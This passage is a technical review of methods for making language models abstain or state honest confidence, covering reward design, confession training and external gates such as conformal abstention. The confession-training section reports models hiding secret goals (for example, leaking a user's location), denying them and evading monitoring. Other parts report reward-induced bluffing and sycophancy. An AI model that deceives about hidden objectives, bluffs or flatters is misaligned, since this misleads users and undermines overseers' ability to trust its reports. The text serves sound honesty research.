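The training data would therefore still contain a date for about half of such people, and would train the model to state it. The labels also apply only to the model that produced them, so a developer has to produce new ones for each new model.

Wei and colleagues compared this method with other kinds of fine-tuning on four sets of factual questions. The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 8B when it had no documents to consult. Coverage and selective risk can be calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers.

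| Fine-tuning | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 85.2% | 62% |
| Examples with correct answers only | 24.8% | 75.2% | 100% | 75% |
| Examples with some "I don't know" | 19.9% | 33.5% | 53.4% | 63% |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 100% | 63% |
| Reward that treats abstaining as neutral | 31.0% | 20.5% | 51.5% | 40% |

Training on the "I don't know" examples removed more than a third of the wrong answers, but selective risk didn't improve. If the original model had withheld answers at random until it reached the same coverage, it would have had 20.1% right and 33.3% wrong, almost exactly the trained model's results. Another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, did learn something about which answers to withhold, and its selective risk fell from 73% to 54%. But its share of right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 9.8%.

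Training on correct answers alone made Llama worse. It stopped abstaining and got three quarters of the questions wrong. Every training example gave a confident answer, even about facts the model had never learned, so it learned to answer even when it lacked the facts. Similarly, a model that a company fine-tunes on facts about its products may learn some of them, but also learn to answer every question about the products.

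### Rewards that distinguish a wrong answer from none

The last two rows of the table come from reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues used GRPO, a common method that has the model answer the same question several times and reinforces the replies that score above the group's average.

A reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer encourages a model to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and discourages abstaining on questions it usually gets right. This happens when training reinforces replies that score above the average of several attempts at the same question. Suppose a model tries a question four times, gives three wrong answers and says "I don't know" once. The average is −0.75, so training reinforces "I don't know". If the other three answers are right, the average is 0.75, and training discourages "I don't know". If "I don't know" scored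 −1, like a wrong answer, all four replies in the first case would score the same, and training would not favor the honest one.

In the table, this reward cut Llama's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5% and lowered its right answers by only about one percentage point. This is good evidence that training can improve when a model abstains, as well as how often.

A developer can make the model more cautious by raising the reward for "I don't know". If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, raising that reward from 0 to 0.5 means the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident, rather than 50%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* reports that moderate rewards for abstaining worked best, particularly in larger models. Showing the model examples of abstention before the reward training also helped it abstain when it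 should, if the examples were used carefully.

According to *KARL* (2026), a fixed reward of this kind can also make a model abstain too much early in training. Most groups of replies at that stage contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining always scores higher. Once every reply in a group is "I don't know", all the scores are equal, so the model has nothing to learn from and can't recover. *KARL* gives the scoring from *TruthRL* as an example, although the models in *TruthRL* didn't collapse into always abstaining. The model's initial accuracy probably matters, since a model that is seldom right at first will produce few groups in which an answer scores higher than an abstention.

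### When a reward teaches bluffing

Two training runs can use the same final reward and still produce one honest model and one that bluffs. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied this with logic problems and with programs that might contain bugs. On the logic problems, honesty survived in every run where the honest verdict started with a higher expected reward than a bluff, though it dipped first in some of them.

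A larger payoff for honesty isn't always better. When the payoff ratio was 3, both models trained on code called about half of the correct programs buggy. They had learned to report a bug, which was the honest verdict for a faulty program, even when the program was correct.

In another experiment, training began with a generous payoff, which was later cut. The model stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. When the same model trained at the lower payoff from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15%, and it was still at most 47% after 160 training steps. So a developer can't judge a reward only by whether it favors honesty at the end of training. If the model learns to bluff early, it may rarely give the honest verdict, which leaves training with few honest replies to reinforce.

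Even when honesty collapsed on an easier set of logic problems, a simple probe fitted before the training could still be used to recover the truth from the model's internal activity. The training had changed what the model wrote but left its knowledge in place. Similarly, in the earlier result on unanswerable questions, models often had a usable signal of doubt but answered anyway.

### Rewards for stated confidence

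Instead of choosing between an answer and "I don't know", a model can answer and add how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with a reward that depends on both:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. The squared part is the Brier score, a standard measure from weather forecasting. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is

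$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.36 if it states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. When $q = p$, the average reward is $p^2$, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

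A model could get a perfect calibration score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under this rule, that answer earns a total reward of exactly 0, while an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stated with 30% confidence, earns 0.09 on average, so training favors the honest attempt. Another common scoring rule would reverse this by replacing the Brier part with the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. The honest attempt would then earn an average of 0.3 − 0.61, or −0.31, while the deliberately wrong answer would still earn 0, so training would encourage wrong answers. Damani and colleagues prove that their guarantee requires a penalty with a limit, which the logarithmic penalty doesn't have.

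They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required information from two paragraphs, and for many questions they removed one or both paragraphs. The table compares the result with ordinary training, which rewards only right answers. The AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
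|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions like those in training** | | | |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Reward with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| **Six other tests** | | | |
| Before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with confidence | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence contained no information about which answers were right. The new reward fixed much of this while lowering accuracy on familiar questions by less than one point.

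On the other six tests, calibration error was seven times as high as on familiar questions, though still less than half of what ordinary training produced. With an error of 0.21, answers marked 80% might be right only 59% of the time. The AUROC hardly changed, so the model could still rank its answers from most to least likely to be right about as well as before, but its confidence estimates were wrong. A developer could correct the estimates with a sample of graded answers from the new subject.

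The ranking is far from perfect, since an AUROC of 0.69 means that the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 31% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer. After ordinary training, the average probability of the answer's tokens separated right from wrong slightly better on the familiar questions, with an AUROC of 0.72, but worse on the other questions, with 0.60. It was poorly calibrated on all of them, because a reasoning model has usually settled on an answer before writing it and so gives it a high probability.

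Damani and colleagues also tried a version for mathematics that was first trained on 500 written examples of how to reason about uncertainty. It had the best calibration of all, so a developer who measured only calibration would have chosen it, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped considerably. They suspect that training on the examples made the model lose some of its earlier knowledge.

### Training a model to confess

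A third kind of training teaches the model to tell the truth about its first answer afterward, without trying to change that answer. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) wrote 385 school-level questions and made two short conversations from each, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model truthfully says yes or no. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations.

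The researchers also tested the model in much harder situations. Its system prompt gave it a goal and told it to keep that goal confidential. In one task, it had to book travel for a conference using only American Airlines, regardless of price. In another, it had to plan a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. Some tasks ran to 150 turns. Afterward, they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

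When it had a hidden goal, the original GPT-4.1 always denied it, while the fine-tuned version almost always admitted it. The fine-tuned version also revealed 28% to 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task. When there was no hidden goal, it falsely admitted to one at most 1% of the time. These results are impressive because the model was fine-tuned on only 770 examples, none of which mentioned secret goals.

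These confessions were easy in one respect, because the model could read its goal in the prompt while answering. It didn't need to examine its own internal states, as it would to explain how it added 36 and 59. The confessions also described what the prompt had told the model to do, whether or not it had succeeded, so an auditor who wants to know what happened to the user's location would still have to check the email log.

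Questioning worked best when it began with a multiple-choice question and moved to more open ones. Starting with "What is your secret objective?" led to more denials. Questions about whether the model had done something harmful were less effective than questions about hidden objectives.

Confession training didn't make the model behave better. The model completed its secret goals about as often as before and evaded monitoring just as well. The training was useful only because someone questioned the model.

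Training on wrong answers, even answers the model then takes back, could also make it less accurate. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software switches off while the model does its normal work, so it can't affect the original answer. According to the same paper, OpenAI trains confessions in the model's normal weights but rewards them separately from the task, so admitting a failure doesn't lower the score for the answer.

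Models can also make false confessions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested 14 models with deliberately implanted bad habits by training other models to imitate them and then questioning the imitators. Confession rates varied greatly with the habit and the question. One imitator of a harmless model had no bad habit to report, yet it gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession whose details came largely from the question. A confession is therefore a reason to investigate, but the developer still needs a log or another record to confirm it.

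### Results in released models

Experiments on small models show what a method can do, but developers combine many methods in the models they release. OpenAI's SimpleQA results from August 2025 are useful because they cover several pairs of older and newer models, all tested without web access. Coverage and selective risk can be calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
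|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 99% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 48% | 54% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 100% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 95% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 96% | 54% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 93% | 51% |

The small reasoning model improved most. If o4-mini had withheld answers at random until its coverage was also 48%, it would have answered about 12% of the questions correctly, compared with 22% for the newer model. However, o4-mini might have done as well as the newer model if it had kept only its most confident answers.

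The larger models changed much less. gpt-5-thinking, which the same company released at the same time as the smaller model, abstained on only 5% of the questions and got 40% wrong. More capable models don't automatically abstain more. How often a model abstains depends heavily on how its developer trained it, and the rate can differ by a factor of ten within one model family.

gpt-5-thinking did much better when it wrote longer answers. OpenAI asked it for biographies and detailed explanations and had o3 check every factual claim against the web. On three sets of such prompts, gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3, even when it couldn't browse. On SimpleQA, its share of wrong answers was only 13% lower than o3's. One likely reason is that a model writing a biography can leave out a birthday it isn't sure of, while SimpleQA asks for exactly that kind of fact.

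These comparisons don't isolate fine-tuning, since the newer models may also have had better pretraining. Still, the gains without browsing must come from the models themselves, because they had no outside sources.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is an honesty failure when a model endorses a claim it would otherwise reject. Looking back on the flattering GPT-4o update described earlier, OpenAI wrote that system prompts are easy to modify but have less effect than changes in training.

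In training GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of test messages, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main and 0.040 for gpt-5-thinking. The lower score alone isn't very convincing, because a model trained on a score can learn to improve it without becoming less sycophantic. Early tests with real users are better evidence. Sycophantic replies were 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

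*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit, supports this. It tested both models through the ordinary chat interface and found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and did less to reinforce delusions. But even the updated models showed substantial levels of harmful behavior. The audit also tested one model twice through OpenAI's developer service, two months apart, and the model's behavior completely reversed. Developers who rely on a fix in the weights therefore depend on later updates to preserve it.

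OpenAI's claim about system prompts is plausible, but it published no test comparing a better prompt with better training on the same model. Which works better probably depends on the problem. Anthropic (2026) reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. Changes to the system prompt of Anthropic's own app largely fixed this, and the company planned to address it in training for later models. A prompt can therefore be a good first fix, but training also reaches applications whose developers write their own prompts.

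### Questions the training didn't cover

Many questions have no answer that a model could give. If a vet prescribes a dog 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, nobody can calculate the dose without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions from 20 sources. Some leave out essential details, some rest on a false premise, and others ask about things that nobody knows or that have changed since the model was trained.

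Their main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Asking for the dog's weight and pointing out the false premise both count as abstaining. OpenAI reported a recall of 0.53 for gpt-5-thinking and 0.44 for o3. So gpt-5-thinking still gave a definite answer to 47% of the questions, about one sixth less than o3's 56%. The same training had cut deceptive replies by 90% on the charts with missing images.

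This fits the earlier concern that the model mainly learned to handle the gaps it was trained on. OpenAI also reported recall but not precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate), so some of the gain may have come from needless abstentions.

Fine-tuning can have uneven effects, as results from earlier models show. Kirichenko and colleagues examined Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Training on examples and then on human preferences improved recall for most kinds of question. But recall for questions with missing details dropped sharply after the first stage, possibly because the examples included few such questions. The last stage, which rewarded correct solutions to mathematics problems and following instructions that software could check, lowered recall overall.

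Two reasoning models also abstained less than the ordinary models they were built from, by an average of 24%. They sometimes made up details missing from a question and solved the resulting problem. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions but no better, and sometimes worse, at recognizing unanswerable ones. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and gpt-5-thinking's improvement over o3 shows that later reasoning models could do better.

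Kirichenko and colleagues found that models' written reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. This casts doubt on their conclusion that models have a basic inability to reason about uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models detected internally that a problem had no solution but did not report this. These models seem to have had much of the necessary information and failed to act on it, which better training should be able to correct.

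Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a system prompt that described when a model should abstain. It raised abstention recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many more unnecessary abstentions. For an application whose users often leave out details, this is an easy first step that doesn't require access to the weights.

### Will better training make outside fixes unnecessary?

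Models have improved so quickly that a developer might prefer to wait for the next one instead of building checks around the current one. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. Queen and Zou repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted trends to estimate how much of each effect remained.

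By September 2026, 22 of the 50 findings (44%) had expired, meaning at most a fifth of the original effect remained. Another 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had strengthened. Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception had expired, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it.

In 2023, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews didn't exist. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made up a reference when given the same prompts, so better prompting can't explain the change. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes the rate of invented references for leading models as at or near zero.

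The study doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the improvement. The models also differed in size, pretraining and how much they reasoned, and any of these could have helped. Models may also have improved more on widely cited failures than on obscure ones, because developers knew about the widely cited ones and could train against them.

A failure can also remain a problem after the finding has "expired". If the effect is simply the rate of invented references, the finding would have expired once the rate fell from 55% to 11%, but a lawyer still couldn't file a brief in which one reference in nine was invented. A trend across 20 models can also reach the threshold while some of the models still fail often, so a developer has to test the model they plan to use.

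Several of the findings that only weakened are honesty failures. Models still invent names of software packages and make up facts in specialized fields. Training on rare facts can help with the facts it includes, but it can't include them all. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, Llama answered 31.0% of questions correctly without documents when it was trained with a reward that treated abstaining as neutral. With retrieved documents and the same kind of reward, it answered 44.4% correctly and gave slightly fewer wrong answers. The documents supplied facts that the model had only learned to admit it didn't know.

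A newer model can behave worse than the one before it. Anthropic found Mythos 5 slightly less well behaved than the earlier Mythos Preview in its alignment tests, and Claude Opus 4.6 made up the results of missing tools more often than Opus 4.5. A check outside the model still works if a new version brings back an old failure.

The three findings that became stronger are that models more readily praise something when the user has said they like it, favor their own writing when judging, and pick some numbers too often when asked for random ones. These problems are narrower than a general rise in sycophancy, and Queen and Zou's results don't explain why they got worse.

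All three have simple fixes outside the model. If a user says they love their essay and asks for an opinion, the software can send the essay to the model in a new conversation without that remark. The context is then the same whatever the user said, so the remark can't affect the verdict. When self-preference is a concern, a different model can judge the work, and a one-line program can pick the random number.

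## Selective prediction and reject options

Software outside a model can also decide which of the model's answers reach the user. In selective prediction, the model answers every question, and a separate program scores how likely each answer is to be right. A reject option then withholds answers that score below a cutoff, so the user sees "I don't know" or waits for a person to reply. The model's weights stay the same, and the developer can make the system more or less cautious by changing the cutoff.

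### Chow's rule

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) credits C. K. Chow with working out, in 1957, when a system should withhold an answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs $c_e$, withholding an answer costs $c_r$, and a right answer costs nothing. If an answer is right with probability $p$, giving it costs $(1-p)\,c_e$ on average. The system should give it only when this is less than $c_r$, which means

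$$p > 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_e}.$$

Take the insurer whose software checks contracts for flood cover. If a wrong answer costs $50 to put right and an employee can read the contract for $5, the software should answer only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. If the employee costs $25, the threshold falls to 50%. (The thresholds for grading tests, described earlier, come from the same calculation.)

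Chow's rule requires a calibrated probability, and most confidence scores aren't calibrated well enough. A developer can still use a score that only ranks answers by reliability, but has to find the threshold by grading a sample of answers.

### Ten answers and two thresholds

Suppose a developer grades ten answers and sorts them by score.

| Score | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
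|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

With no threshold, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 40%. A threshold of 0.5 withholds the last two answers, both wrong, so coverage is 80% and selective risk is 2/8, or 25%. A threshold of 0.8 leaves five answers, one of them wrong, so coverage is 50% and selective risk is 20%.

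Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 withholds three more answers, one false and two right. This is worthwhile only if giving a false answer is more than three times as bad as withholding an answer.

A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every possible coverage. The risk usually falls as the system answers fewer questions, but here it rises from 17% at 60% coverage to 33% at 30% coverage, because the wrong answer with a score of 0.93 makes up a growing share of the remaining answers. Only a threshold above 0.93 removes that answer, and the system then answers just two questions.

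The area under the curve summarizes how well a score ranks answers. For these ten answers, the area is 0.22, the average of the selective risks at coverages of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. A perfect ranking of the same answers would give 0.11, and a random one 0.40 on average.

### Sources of a confidence score

The score that needs the least extra computation is the average of the log probabilities of the answer's tokens, because the model already computes those probabilities. This score can drop when a model splits its probability between "7 March" and "March 7", even though both are the same date. Some commercial services also don't provide token probabilities. A developer can have an open model score the text instead, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the open model's uncertainty about the answer, which may differ from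 that of the model that wrote it.

Stated confidence takes only a few extra tokens and works with any model, but it can be useless after ordinary training, as the previous section showed. A variant called P(True) puts the model's answer in a new prompt, along with a question about whether it is true, and compares the model's probabilities for "True" and "False". This requires one more short run of the model.

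Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the steps. The software samples several answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, so "7 March" and "March 7" count as one answer. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

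$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Suppose a model answers a question about someone's birthday ten times, giving one date six times, another three times and a third once. The entropy of these answers is about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. The software withholds the answer when the entropy is too high.

This method takes a lot of computation because the model has to generate perhaps ten extra answers to each question, and another model has to compare their meanings. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a way to estimate the entropy with less computation, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids the extra answers by predicting the entropy from the model's internal activity.

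A probe can also predict directly whether an answer is right. Zhang and colleagues, who argued for comparing abstention methods at equal coverage, fitted a simple statistical model to the internal activity at the last token of each answer. They used up to 10,000 training questions per dataset, and another language model graded the answers. The fitted probe takes almost no compute to run, but the developer needs access to the model's internal activity and has to refit the probe whenever the model changes.

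It isn't clear which score is best in general. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several on six question sets, using the small open model Gemma 3 4B. Token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.66, semantic entropy 0.63 and P(True) 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Their own score, which measures how strongly the model's stored knowledge changes its internal state, reached 0.79, but they had trained it on graded answers, unlike the other three scores in this comparison.

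Zhang and colleagues found a clearer advantage for semantic entropy. Of the answers a gate withheld, 85% were wrong when it used semantic entropy, compared with 59% when it used token probabilities.

### A gate and fine-tuning on the same model

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a gate does better than training the same model to abstain. They used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. They set the gate's threshold so that the gated model answered the same share of questions as the model trained to abstain. The table shows the selective risk of three training methods and of a gate that used a probe, averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set.

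| Method for training abstention | Model trained to abstain | Gate on the original model | Gate on a model trained for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning (examples labeled "sure" or "unsure") | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (abstaining scores 0) | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO (value of abstaining varies during training) | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The gate on the original model beat two of the three training methods but lost to the third, TruthRL, by 4.5 percentage points. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues separated two ways of reducing risk, which were giving better answers and making better choices about which answers to withhold.

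Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and a gate withholds 20 answers, 16 of them wrong. Of the remaining 80 answers, 24 are wrong, so the selective risk is 30%. If training corrects four of those 24 without causing new errors, the risk falls to 25%, although the system is no better at choosing what to withhold.

TruthRL's advantage came mainly from more accurate answers. About 84% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong, almost the same share as for a gate using semantic entropy. But the training also corrected more answers than it made wrong, for a net gain of about 5% of the questions answered. Research on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, had already found that training one to reject uncertain cases can help mainly by making it classify more accurately.

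The next step was to train the model for accuracy and let the gate decide when to abstain. The last column of the table shows the results. A model trained this way rarely abstains by itself, but a gate can withhold many of its wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues tried three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining. Across all 27 comparisons, the accuracy-trained model with a gate had an average risk 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and did better in 17 of them.

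Most of this lead came from Qwen3-8B, where the gap was 5.1 points. Qwen3-8B was the only one of the three models trained to reason before answering. The other two reasoned briefly because they were prompted to, and on those models the two approaches were about equally good, with TruthRL ahead by 0.3 points on average.

The gate's clearer advantage is that a developer can move its threshold at any time, while a model trained to abstain has a fixed coverage. Retraining with a different reward gave little control over coverage either. In eight of nine settings, the three versions of TruthRL had coverages within 5 percentage points of each other. In a separate test, raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to −0.9 made coverage drop abruptly, and further increases had little consistent effect.

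All the methods were tested on the same kinds of questions they were trained on, so these results don't show which would be more reliable on unfamiliar ones. For Llama, accuracy training often made confidence scores other than the probe's less reliable. The probe's scores stayed more reliable, probably because the researchers refitted the probe after that training.

### A gate combined with an instruction

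An application developer who can't train the model can add a gate to an instruction to abstain. Hintsanen, whose test with unanswerable questions came up earlier, calls this a composite abstention architecture. The gate combines three scores between 0 and 1, none of which requires access to the model's internals:

- $A$ is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority.
- $P$ is how similar the answer stays when the software rephrases the question.
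- $C$ is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied documents.

The software computes a support deficit,

$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3},$$

and withholds the answer if $S$ is above 0.55. It also withholds the answer if the model follows the instruction and abstains.

Hintsanen tested this on 50 handmade questions, ten in each of five categories: answerable, unanswerable, conflicting sources, related but insufficient documents, and unanswerable with pressure to answer. The table shows how often each system gave an answer it shouldn't have.

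| Model | Neither | Instruction only | Gate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

Adding the gate to the instruction did not help two of the models, and it prevented one more error in 50 questions for GPT-3.5-turbo. That is little benefit for a combination that takes about 22 model calls per question. The gate alone never withheld an answer to any of the ten answerable questions, whereas the instruction made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini decline one of them.

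The gate did better in a second test, in which Hintsanen gave the models 100 questions with no documents and counted only abstention as correct. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62 with the instruction and on all 100 with the gate. But $C$ is always zero when there are no documents, so an answer could pass only if $A$ and $P$ added up to at least 1.35 out of 2. A system that withheld every answer would also have scored 100%. The test shows that a gate can enforce abstention when a weak model doesn't follow instructions, but all three models are old, and newer ones may follow the instruction more reliably.

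The gate did worst on questions with conflicting sources, where it let GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answer 70% of the time. All three scores looked good because the models picked one source and repeated its claim consistently, and the words of the claim appeared in the documents.

### Confident errors

Any gate that relies on the model's own uncertainty will miss errors that the model makes with confidence, such as the treaty date that every source gets wrong. Fine-tuning can make such errors more common. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five open models before and after fine-tuning on about 22,000 factual questions. The number of wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95% rose from between 38 and 104 per model to between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times.

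This increase overstates the problem for a gate, because the fine-tuned models also gave many more right answers with that much confidence. At a 95% threshold, selective risk rises from about 3–4% to 11–26%, while coverage rises from 7–13% to 24–40%. A developer who put a fine-tuned model behind a gate designed for the original would still get far more false answers and would need to set a new threshold.

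Sampling more answers often doesn't expose these errors. For about 68% of them, the fine-tuned models kept giving the same wrong answer when asked again. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 before fine-tuning but only 0.51 after.

That seems to conflict with the good results for semantic entropy in Zhang and colleagues' study, which also used fine-tuned models. Sampling may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues describe drawing new samples for the confident errors, where disagreement is least likely, and they used a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1, which makes answers vary less. A developer should therefore test semantic entropy on the intended model and settings before adopting it.

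More training can help with errors that a gate can't catch. Standard preference training keeps rewarding a model for widening the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies. Huang and colleagues limited how far the model could widen that gap when it was uncertain. Mistral-7B trained this way made up to 35% fewer confident errors than with the standard method, and did no worse on the general reasoning tests they used. The errors that remain require a source of evidence outside the model.

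### Conformal abstention

A threshold that worked on a graded sample may have worked partly by luck. Conformal abstention allows for this and guarantees a limit on errors. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, describe the procedure:

1. The developer collects a calibration set of $n$ questions with known answers, similar to those users will ask.
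2. The system answers each question, and the developer records the confidence score and whether the answer was right.
3. The developer chooses a limit $\alpha$ on the share of all questions that may end in a false answer.
4. For each possible threshold, the software counts the wrong answers $w$ that would get through. It picks the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{w + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha.$$

With 99 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through at most four wrong answers, since (4 + 1)/100 is 5%. The added 1 comes from assuming that the next answer will be wrong. With fewer than 19 questions, no threshold meets a 5% limit, so the system has to abstain every time.

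The guarantee is that the system will give a false answer to the next question with probability at most $\alpha$. It holds for any model and any confidence score, but a poor score makes the system withhold more answers. The probability is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. Stricter versions hold for, say, 95% of calibration sets, but they need a larger safety margin.

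The guarantee also doesn't limit selective risk. A system that answers only 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong gives false answers to 5% of all questions, so it meets a 5% limit. This matters in practice, as an early experiment by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues shows. They gave Google's Gemini Pro questions about people's schedules, with a limit of 10%. With the largest calibration set, a gate using token probabilities withheld 21.9% of answers and gave false answers to 8.4% of all questions. It met the limit, but about 10.8% of the answers it gave were wrong. A gate that counted agreement between samples withheld only 11.2%, and about 7.3% of its answers were wrong. On questions with short answers, the two scores did about equally well. (The model is now obsolete, so the difference between the scores matters more than the exact rates.)

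Xu and colleagues provide a bound on the share of given answers that are right. Suppose a model gets 60% of calibration questions right, and the threshold lets through half of all its answers and 75% of its right ones. Then about 0.6 × 0.75 / 0.5, or 90%, of the given answers are right. Their bound is this calculation with small corrections for the size of the calibration set. It treats the model's accuracy on that set as its true accuracy, so it is only approximate when the set is small. Across six sets of questions, their method had the best result in their comparison, but on average a quarter of the given answers were still wrong.

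### When the questions change

These guarantees require future questions to resemble the calibration questions. More precisely, the next question must be as likely to have come at any point among the calibration questions as after them. This assumption fails if a chatbot built for one country is released in another, or if users start asking about an event that happened after training.

A change in the mix of questions is enough to push the share of false answers over the limit. Suppose a gate lets through false answers to 2% of common questions and 20% of obscure ones. If 10% of the calibration questions are obscure, the gate lets through false answers to 3.8% of the whole set, which meets a 5% limit. If half of users' questions are obscure, the share rises to 11%.

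One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each kind of question, and *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) develops a method of this type. If the limit holds within each group, it still holds when the mix of groups changes. But every group needs enough graded questions, and a new kind of question may not fit any group. Developers should therefore keep grading a sample of recent answers and reset the threshold when the results drift.

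A small sample can miss its target by chance, even if the questions haven't changed. In *Unsure but Certain* (2026), a gate let through 70% of answers in a live run, more than intended, but the run had only 40 questions. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds on half of a set of medical exam questions to reach 75% accuracy. With one model, the answers above the threshold were 81.0% right on the first half and 72.2% right on the second. These are about 17 of 21 and 13 of 18 answers, so chance could easily explain the drop.

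### Long answers and lost answers

A single score doesn't work well for a long answer, which may contain both true and false claims. If each of 20 claims in a biography has an independent 95% chance of being right, only 36% of such biographies contain no errors. A strict gate would withhold most of the biographies, although nearly all their claims are true.

The software can instead score each claim and remove only the doubtful ones. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch et al., 2023) showed that a conformal method can pick out phrases or sentences that are each correct, with a guarantee like the one above. Chakrabarti adapted semantic entropy to single claims by generating 25 answers to the same prompt and having another model check whether each one supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The entropy is high when the answers are split, but it would be zero if all 25 contradicted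 the claim, so the software should also check that the answers support the claim.

Filtering requires the software to split the answer into claims correctly, and removing one sentence can change the meaning of the next. The remaining text may also mislead by omission, for example if a drug summary keeps the benefits and drops an uncertain but important warning.

Users also lose correct answers. In Luo and colleagues' medical test, the models got 57% to 59% of questions right without a gate. The best one met the 75% target by answering 3% of the questions, with 78.9% of those answers right. Users would have received about 30 of the more than 700 correct answers the model could give. This may be acceptable if each withheld answer goes to a doctor who would have checked it anyway, but few people would use a chatbot that declines 97% of their questions.

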